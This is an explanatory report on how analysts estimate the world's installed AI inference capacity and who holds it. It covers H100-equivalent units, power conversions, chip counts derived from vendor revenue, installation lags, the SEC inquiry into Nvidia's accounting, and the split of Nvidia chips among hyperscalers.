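# Estimating the size and distribution of installed AI inference capacity

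## What inference capacity means and how it is measured

AI inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer, code or a ranking of advertisements. Inference capacity is the amount of computing equipment available for this work. No company or government publishes a full count of it, so analysts estimate it from chip sales, company filings, satellite images and electricity use. Much of the public data comes from the research organisation Epoch AI.

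The distribution of AI inference capacity matters for governance because a regulator can inspect a handful of large companies far more easily than thousands of small ones. Estimating how much of the world's AI inference governments would see if they watched only the largest providers requires estimates of total installed capacity and of how much each holder has. The result also depends on how "capacity" and "provider" are defined, since each has several meanings.

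### One stock of chips, two kinds of work

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its outputs, by processing large amounts of data. Inference then uses the finished parameters to produce outputs. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most AI chips can do either. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data centre processor built for this arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. In March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, two buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were running training and inference on the same model of Nvidia rack.

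A whole data centre can switch from training to inference without any machines being moved. Elon Musk wrote, in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, that SpaceX's AI division had moved its training from Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, to the newer Colossus 2 before SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and use it to improve service for Claude subscribers.

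So inference capacity is a changing fraction of one stock:

inference capacity = operational stock of AI chips × inference share

The inference share is the fraction of the stock that is running inference over a given period. It varies by company and year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference in 2025 and half for research and training, which had taken a larger share in 2024. Small changes in the share matter. If the world's operational stock equals 16 million Nvidia H100s, a shift of ten percentage points towards inference adds inference capacity equal to 1.6 million H100s, more than the Abilene campus holds.

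Inference also includes uses other than chatbots. Google and Meta run large models to choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset on who holds the world's AI chips, treats this as one of the main uses of the two companies' computing. A regulator interested only in general-purpose language models would count less capacity than one interested in all AI.

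A few chips are suited more to inference than to training. Amazon sells the Inferentia line, and OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeno. OpenAI reported that Jalapeno beat Nvidia's GB300 on power efficiency and response speed, which both matter a lot in serving users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, pointed out that OpenAI ran those tests itself and that Nvidia had already superseded the GB300. If specialised chips spread, it will be less safe to assume that any AI chip could be doing either training or inference.

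### From sale to use

Published totals of AI chips count them at different stages between sale and use. Sellers such as Nvidia record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the eventual owner. The installed base consists of chips that sellers have delivered and owners have not retired. The operational base is the subset already running in data centres. Only some of those chips are running inference at any moment, and they are partly idle when there are few requests.

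When sales are growing rapidly, far more chips have been delivered than are operating. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cumulative sales by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to come online, and about 12 million if they take two. The evidence on the delay is thin. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year, but these figures exclude any time that chips spend with server assemblers.

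Chip retirements affect these totals less than installation delays do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind the totals, does not explicitly deduct chips that owners have scrapped. But if the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of it. Scrapping all of them would lower the total by about 11%, which is less than the effect of a one-quarter delay in installation.

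### Owner, host and user

A chip's owner, its host (the company that runs the building it is in), and its user (the company that decides what it computes) can be three different companies.

At the Abilene data centre, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The data centre developer Crusoe developed the buildings, which are on a campus run by Lancium. Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips, while Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $15 billion for the buildings, TechSpot reported. Crusoe is also working with Microsoft, a competitor of OpenAI, on two more buildings next door that OpenAI had declined to take, according to Fortune (2026).

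A monitoring rule has to be based on one of these roles or specify how to combine them. Oracle can count the chips at Abilene, Crusoe knows the buildings and their power supply, and OpenAI knows which models are running. A regulator who added up reports from all three would count the same chips three times. A regulator who asked only chip owners would attribute the equivalent of a million H100s to Oracle and might never learn that OpenAI decides how they are used.

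Many arrangements involve more companies than this one. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. It also runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue without controlling the machines. Epoch AI estimates that adding this computing to OpenAI's total would raise it by around 25%. Under the definition above, Microsoft is the user of those chips, even though the models are OpenAI's. Outsiders do not know who the user is at many individual data centres, since AI companies and their landlords often keep the terms secret.

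### H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much. The usual remedy is to convert them all into one reference chip, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, compares peak arithmetic speed:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The divisor is the H100's speed. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. For chips that cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead. "Dense" means the speed excludes a shortcut that lets a chip skip some zeros. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds with the shortcut, which doubles them, so the headline figure of 3,958 trillion operations per second for an H100 is twice its dense speed.

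Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Colossus 1's roughly 220,000 GPUs count as about 300,000 H100e because, as TechInformed noted, the site mixes H100s and H200s with the much faster GB200.

### IT power and facility power

Companies tend to announce data centres in megawatts, so analysts also need a way to get from electricity to chips. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI links them in two steps:

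IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about a site. The more familiar average PUE divides the site's total energy use over a period by the energy its IT equipment used, and is usually lower because the period includes cool days. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025.

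The Abilene campus provides a check on these formulas. Using imagery up to July 2026, Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 824 MW and its computing capacity at 1,019,000 H100e. A press report quoted in M.G. Siegler's newsletter said Oracle was buying about 400,000 GB200 chips for the site. Dividing Epoch AI's figures by this chip count gives about 2.5 H100e and 2.1 kW of IT power per chip. Removing the factor of 1.14 leaves 1.8 kW for each chip's share of its server. Multiplying 824 MW by 1.4 gives 1.15 GW of facility power, close to the 1.2 GW that TechSpot reported for the finished campus. The figures agree well, although they are not fully independent.

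Announcements often don't specify whether they mean facility power, IT power, or the rated power of the chips alone. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, mistaking facility power for IT power inflates the estimated number of chips by 40%. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures arithmetic, but memory speed often limits inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 140 billion operations, so the chip's 1,979 trillion operations per second would be enough for about 14,000 tokens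 per second.

Operators narrow this gap by serving many users together, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But each conversation needs its own memory to store intermediate results that the chip would otherwise have to recompute, so free memory limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

The H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, shows how this affects the unit. The memory figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the operations figures come from the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. The last two rows use the example of the 70 GB model.

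| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| H100e | 1 | 1 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Passes through a 70 GB model per second | 48 | 69 |
| Memory left over for conversations | 10 GB | 71 GB |

The H100 and H200 have the same H100e value, but the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the output on a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Wing VC is an investment firm and the figure is a best case, but some advantage is expected because the H200 has faster memory. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* also warns customers that slow memory can hold back a chip with a high peak speed. H100e is a better measure for the first stage of a request, when the chip reads the user's prompt, because the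 chip can process the prompt's tokens together and is more often limited by how fast it does arithmetic.

Newer systems widen the discrepancy, partly because the work has changed. AI agents carry out long tasks over many steps and keep a great deal of text in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such tasks now dominate the traffic of deployed models. To measure capacity for this work, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch AI that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On this index a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, compared with 2.5 in H100e, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Because of the links alone, a GB300 in a rack that joins 72 GPUs has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip with the same silicon in a group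 of eight.

The choice of unit can therefore change how companies' capacities compare. A company with 100,000 GB300s and one with 250,000 H100s each have 250,000 H100e, but on Li's index the first has ten times the agentic inference capacity of the second. The unit also affects growth rates. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) compares the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing.

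The newer measure also has a weakness, because its results depend on the workload. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a benchmark in which a GB300 supported 57.5 simultaneous agents and an H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. That is well above 25, even though the H200 is the better of the two older chips. Output also varies on a single machine, so a capacity figure in tokens means little without the number of users and the speed they receive. Nexithon Technologies cites tests in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests (32 per request) and about 800 for five (161 per request).

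Number precision is a smaller problem. Epoch AI argues that the choice of 8 bits usually makes no difference, because halving the precision tends to double the speed of every chip. But precision can affect comparisons when only some chips run faster at lower precision. The think tank IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Nvidia's Blackwell chips were rated at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if they were rated at 4.

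H100e remains the common unit because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet and because the public estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips use it. It works well for measuring the size of the stock, but it understates the inference capacity of the newest systems, and therefore of the companies that hold most of them.

### The holders

Five groups hold the equipment. Hyperscalers are US technology companies that run computing on a very large scale: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, under broader definitions, Oracle. Epoch AI attributes most of the world's AI computing to them. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and dozens of smaller firms. Colocation hosts provide buildings, power and cooling for computers that others own, so their capacity overlaps with the other groups' capacity. Enterprises and research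 laboratories buy their own servers, often for control or privacy. Consumers own phones, personal computers and gaming graphics cards, which can run small models well enough that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has planned separate benchmarks for desktop and portable machines.

Some holders don't fit this scheme well. Governments support "sovereign AI" projects to build up national computing. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies, many of them neoclouds, own most of the projects. Epoch AI groups Chinese buyers by nationality, whatever their business. SpaceX trains its own models on chips it owns and now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which makes it both an AI developer and a cloud company.

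## Counting chips from sellers' revenue

A handful of companies design almost all of the world's AI chips, and most of them report their sales to investors every quarter. Buyers are more numerous and disclose less, so analysts can best estimate the total from sales. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, the basis for the estimate of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the computing power, so the Nvidia estimate affects the total most.

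### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data centre revenue each quarter but not how many chips it shipped. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation for each chip model is, in essence:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price

Nvidia's compute revenue is its data centre revenue minus revenue from networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. It includes some software and cloud revenue (about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024), so hardware makes up 95–99% of it. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2025 is nearly the same as calendar 2024.

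| Period | Data centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (Feb 2022 to Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 (Feb 2023 to Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 (Feb 2024 to Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2026 (Feb to Oct 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia does not consistently break these sales down by chip, so estimates of each chip's share rely mostly on its executives' remarks about quarterly results. For example, Nvidia disclosed $11 billion of revenue from its Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) in the quarter ending in January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Most of the rest came from the older Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200. The China-only H20, a much slower Hopper chip designed to comply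 with US export rules, made up about 13% of sales from February 2024 until the US government blocked it in April 2025.

A rough version of the calculation for fiscal 2025 takes 80% as the Hopper share and $28,200 as the average price:

$102.3 billion × 80% ÷ $28,200 = 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for H100s and H200s in 2024 add up to about 2.7 million. Most of the gap comes from using the round figure of 80%. Subtracting 3% of the revenue for software and cloud services, $11 billion for Blackwell and about $12 billion for the H20 leaves $76 billion for the H100 and H200. At $28,200 each, that is 2.7 million chips.

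The price is less certain than this agreement suggests. The model uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, and with the 80% share those prices give 3.3 million and 2.6 million chips respectively. To account for such uncertainty, the model repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range, then calculates the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results. For the third quarter of 2024, the median is about 791,000 H100s and H200s, and the range is 676,000 to 930,000.

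### Where the prices come from

Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips. The best evidence for Hopper prices is a remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Both totals look rounded. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price of an H100 between $25,000 and $40,000. That September, the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000.

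Part of the spread comes from what the price includes. A complete server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, so dividing revenue by the bare chip price counts too many chips when Nvidia sells them inside its own servers. This overcount is limited because Dell, Supermicro and other companies assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI estimates that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2023, and it widened its price ranges to allow for them instead of modelling the server market separately.

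Blackwell chips are harder to price individually because Nvidia sells most of them in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of B200s sells for $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other manufacturers. After allowing for both, the model uses $33,000 to $42,000 per B200, a range that Epoch AI calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of its first estimate.

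How revenue is divided among chip models matters even more than the prices, because some chips provide much more computing per dollar than others. The last column below is $1 billion divided by the chip's central price, then multiplied by its H100e.

| Chip | Price range | Central price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (before Hopper) | $10,000–15,000 | $12,000 | 0.32 | 26,000 |
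| H100 and H200, in 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 | 1 | 35,000 |
| H20, in 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,000 | 2.5 | 68,000 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,000 | 2.5 | 59,000 |

If the model assigns a billion dollars of B200 revenue to the H100, it misses about half of the computing power sold. This risk is greatest when Nvidia is switching chip generations, as it was in early 2025 and is again now.

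### Nvidia's own count

Analysts got a rare chance to test the method when Huang disclosed Nvidia's shipments through October 2025, excluding China. He reported 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million chips.

| | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
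|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The two errors partly cancel, leaving a 7% shortfall, which is small for an estimate of this kind. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants, such as the B100. These are less powerful, so the shortfall in computing power would then be smaller than 7%.

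The Hopper estimate fits Nvidia's count partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made the code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the number of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had been. The Blackwell miss of 15% is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be for a chip without a published count.

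The revenue behind the Hopper estimate doesn't quite match Huang's account either. Multiplying compute revenue by Hopper's share gives about $126 billion, compared with Huang's $100 billion. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, which is too many to round to 4 million, or 4.2 million at $30,000 each. Sales of the L40, a lesser data centre chip, could explain a little of the difference, because the model counts them as zero and so includes their revenue in the Hopper total.

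### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own TPUs but buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. An analyst has to work out what Google paid Broadcom and then what each chip cost.

Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of the custom processors, or about $12 billion. For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

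price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Broadcom does not disclose its margin on TPUs, but it is plausibly between 50% and 65%. The same chip would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and $2,860 at 65%, so the same revenue would represent 43% more chips at the lower margin.

The method gives a price of about $4,100 for the TPU v6e, the main TPU of 2025. At that price, a billion dollars buys roughly 230,000 H100e, more than three times as much computing power as it buys in B200s. Comparing Broadcom's revenue with Nvidia's therefore badly understates Google's share of computing power. Outside estimates support the v6e price, but one semiconductor research firm put the newer v7 at $8,000, compared with the model's median of $12,000.

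The estimated mix of TPU versions is another weak point because it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised the mix to reflect faster switches between generations. This raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

Broadcom's accounts are also becoming harder to interpret. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026, up 221% in a year. Less of that growth can safely be attributed to Google, because Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first-generation chip as well, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

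### Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers

Amazon does not publish revenue for its Trainium chips, and Epoch AI later cut its estimate of their number sharply. In January 2026 it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 2.5 million. It had started from satellite images of two large Amazon sites, which suggested about a million chips, and scaled up using guesses about the share of Amazon's fleet at other sites. On 5 February Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March.

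The original estimate was 1.8 times too high. Epoch AI's 90% ranges typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so Amazon's figure would have fallen outside a typical range. The correction removed the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the world total, so it affected Amazon's share far more than the overall count. The new figure is still a little ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running. It also excludes the newer Trainium3, which Epoch AI had too little evidence to estimate.

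AMD reports its revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single data centre figure. It disclosed that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and the model bases its estimate for that year on this figure. The model's 2025 estimates rely on guesses about the AI chips' share of each quarter's revenue, with ranges as wide as 25% to 40%.

The model has no revenue data for Huawei, and analysts disagree on the number of chips. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, although it may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, or 530,000 H100e, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail.

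Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is much better documented. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips in 2025 across all products, including some small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. In 2024 the company sold an estimated 13,901 of these cheaper chips for 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each. At that price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan represents about 7,200 chips, which leaves about 110,000 data centre chips. Each has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so this estimate, one of the most precise in the dataset, covers less than 0.2% of the world's total.

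Epoch AI estimates that the chips it leaves out probably make up less than 10% of the total. These include Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi, chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and Meta's in-house chips. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The 10% figure is based partly on the team's sense that it would have heard about any other company selling chips on AMD's scale.

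### Totals and growth

The first public total came on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e. That total included Nvidia data only through October 2025, and adding the rest of the year raised it to about 20 million.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored graphic, puts the combined sales of the five companies it includes at about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. That is more than a fifth of everything sold since 2022. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the quarter's total, followed by Google with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000.

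The amount of AI computing power sold each quarter is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1). In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier figure was higher because it included 2023, when sales of the new H100 surged and growth was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

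Google's purchases have been growing faster than this. Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more chips than in the second quarter, but twice as much computing power, because the newer models are faster.

If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, sellers would have delivered about 22 million more by the end of September 2026, bringing the cumulative total to roughly 42 million. Li found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and multiplying the 16 million sold by September 2025 by 2.6 also gives about 42 million. Both calculations draw on the same dataset, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. The 20 million figure is clearly out of date, and the stock has probably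 about doubled since the end of 2025.

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier and almost as much as in the whole of fiscal 2025. If 84% of it was compute revenue, as in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, and all of that came from B300s sold at $43,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 2.1 million chips, or a little over 5 million H100e. The actual mix was different, because Nvidia also announced that its Rubin system had shipped. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin revenue by the end of July, so the October quarter is the first for which the model may need a price, a share of sales and an H100e value for Rubin.

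### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI estimates how many chips were running at the end of 2025 by using its cumulative sales total from one or two quarters earlier, to allow for installation time. A one-quarter lag gives 16 million H100e, the total for the end of September, and a two-quarter lag gives 12 million, the total for the end of June.

When the stock grows at a steady rate, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

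operational share = annual growth factor ^ (−lag in years)

If the stock of chips sold triples each year, 76% of it is running when installation lags sales by one quarter, and 58% when the lag is two quarters. At the more recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the shares are 79% and 62%. With a rough total of 42 million H100e sold by September 2026, about 33 million would be running with a one-quarter lag and 26 million with a two-quarter lag. Slower growth reduces the percentage of chips waiting for installation, but the number waiting is larger than ever.

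The right lag is hard to establish, partly because CoreWeave's installation times exclude the time chips spend with server manufacturers after Nvidia has recorded the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a working assumption of several months between Nvidia's sales and deployment, so one quarter looks like the short end of the range for Nvidia. One quarter may be too long for Amazon's Trainium2 figure, since those chips may already have been running when Amazon counted them.

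A count based on revenue correctly leaves out chips in Nvidia's own warehouse, which have produced no revenue, but it includes chips that Nvidia has sold and that are still waiting at a server manufacturer. A count based on production also includes chips that the company hasn't sold. Cambricon made about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025, or 8% of its output. AMD took an $800 million charge in 2025 on chips that it had designed for China but couldn't sell because of new US export controls. An estimate based on AMD's factory output would have counted those chips as installed.

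Retirement has probably removed much less than 11% of the total, the share held by chips more than two years old. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so the oldest chips in the dataset, from 2022, may be starting to leave service. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and their Chinese equivalents, the A800s, in 2022 and 2023. Scrapping them all would remove the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s, less than 2% of the total at the end of 2025. Retirement will matter more when the larger Hopper generation leaves service, but by then newer chips will probably make up most of the stock.

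### The inquiry into Nvidia's accounting

Nvidia's reported revenue supports well over half of the world total, so everyone who uses these estimates depends on its reliability. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had opened a civil investigation of the company. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarises the reporting up to 21 November. The Journal reported that the investigation covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues. A New York Times source said that the investigation was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges.

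The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and neither Reuters nor the Times could say which accounting issues were under review. Reuters noted that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and that many close without action.

Both outlets pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports revenue by country. In 2025 it began to classify sales by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. According to the Financial Times, revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion when Nvidia stopped disclosing it. If only the geographic breakdown were wrong, this would affect estimates of where the chips went but not the global count. If Nvidia had recorded revenue too early, the chips would still exist, but the installation lag would be longer than analysts assume. The count would be too high only if Nvidia had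 recorded revenue for chips it never delivered. Correcting a 10% overstatement of that kind would lower the world total by 6% or 7%.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* provides a check that does not depend on Nvidia's accounts. It converts Epoch's chip estimates into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make the chips, and compares the results with outside estimates of supply. If the estimates included a large number of nonexistent chips, they would require more parts than suppliers made, although a discrepancy of a few percent would be hard to detect.

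## Dividing the chips among their owners

Sellers' revenue gives a rough count of the world's AI chips but does not show who bought them. Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset divides the total among the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceX's AI division (formerly the separate company xAI) and Chinese customers, with everyone else grouped as "Other".

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the dataset aims to describe which companies control the chips and applies no strict legal or financial test of ownership. For example, it counts Colossus 2 as SpaceX's, although outside investors own part of it. Chips that a cloud company rents out stay in the cloud company's total, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners at the end of 2025, even though they were two of the largest users.

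### Nvidia's largest customers

Nvidia's chips are the hardest to allocate because Nvidia sells to so many companies. It doesn't publish sales by named customer, but it often tells investors what share of data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. It put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about 50% for the quarters ending in January and July 2025. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it instead reported the share from a different group, "hyperscalers", as slightly over 50%.

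Epoch AI takes the first group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to be those four plus Meta. It also assumes that the percentages include chips that reach these companies through server manufacturers. This is reasonable because so much of Nvidia's hardware goes through manufacturers that direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

Two outside estimates help divide the hyperscalers' purchases among them. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each bought in 2024.

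| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue, to January 2025 | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

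For 2024, Epoch AI averaged the two sources and divided by 0.88, because data-centre sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year and hyperscalers presumably don't buy gaming cards. Omdia's figures are more useful as ratios than as counts, since its total for Nvidia is well below Epoch AI's. Meta's own plans imply a slightly higher share than either source. In January 2024 it said it would buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been 12.5% of Epoch AI's Hopper total, but it never confirmed that it did.

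The 2025 column relies more on judgement, because Epoch AI had no newer analyst estimates. It looked for shares that fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. If the large cloud providers made up 50% of data centre revenue and Microsoft, Amazon and Google still had their 2024 shares, Oracle would have accounted for the remaining 13%, as much as Meta, whose capital spending was twice Oracle's. Epoch AI instead raised Oracle to 7–8% and added a little to Amazon and Google. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it scaled down all five companies' shares to total 53%.

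### The check against capital spending

Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, so their capital spending limits how much they could have paid Nvidia. Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2026 was $194 billion. A 13% share of that means Meta spent about $25 billion on Nvidia equipment, or 35% of its $72 billion in capital spending. Microsoft's 21% share comes to about $41 billion, or 37% of its roughly $110 billion.

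Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% because of this comparison. At 11%, the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seems unlikely for a company whose spending was rising fast because of AI. But a second model, which estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, gave 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check rules out large errors for these two companies, but it isn't precise enough to resolve a difference of two or three percentage points.

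Capital spending is a weaker guide to Nvidia purchases for Amazon and Google, because Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and both companies spend on data centres for their own chips. The main evidence that they kept buying from Nvidia in 2025 is press reporting, including a report that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less of Nvidia's chips unlikely for either company. It also considers a share as high as 15% unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

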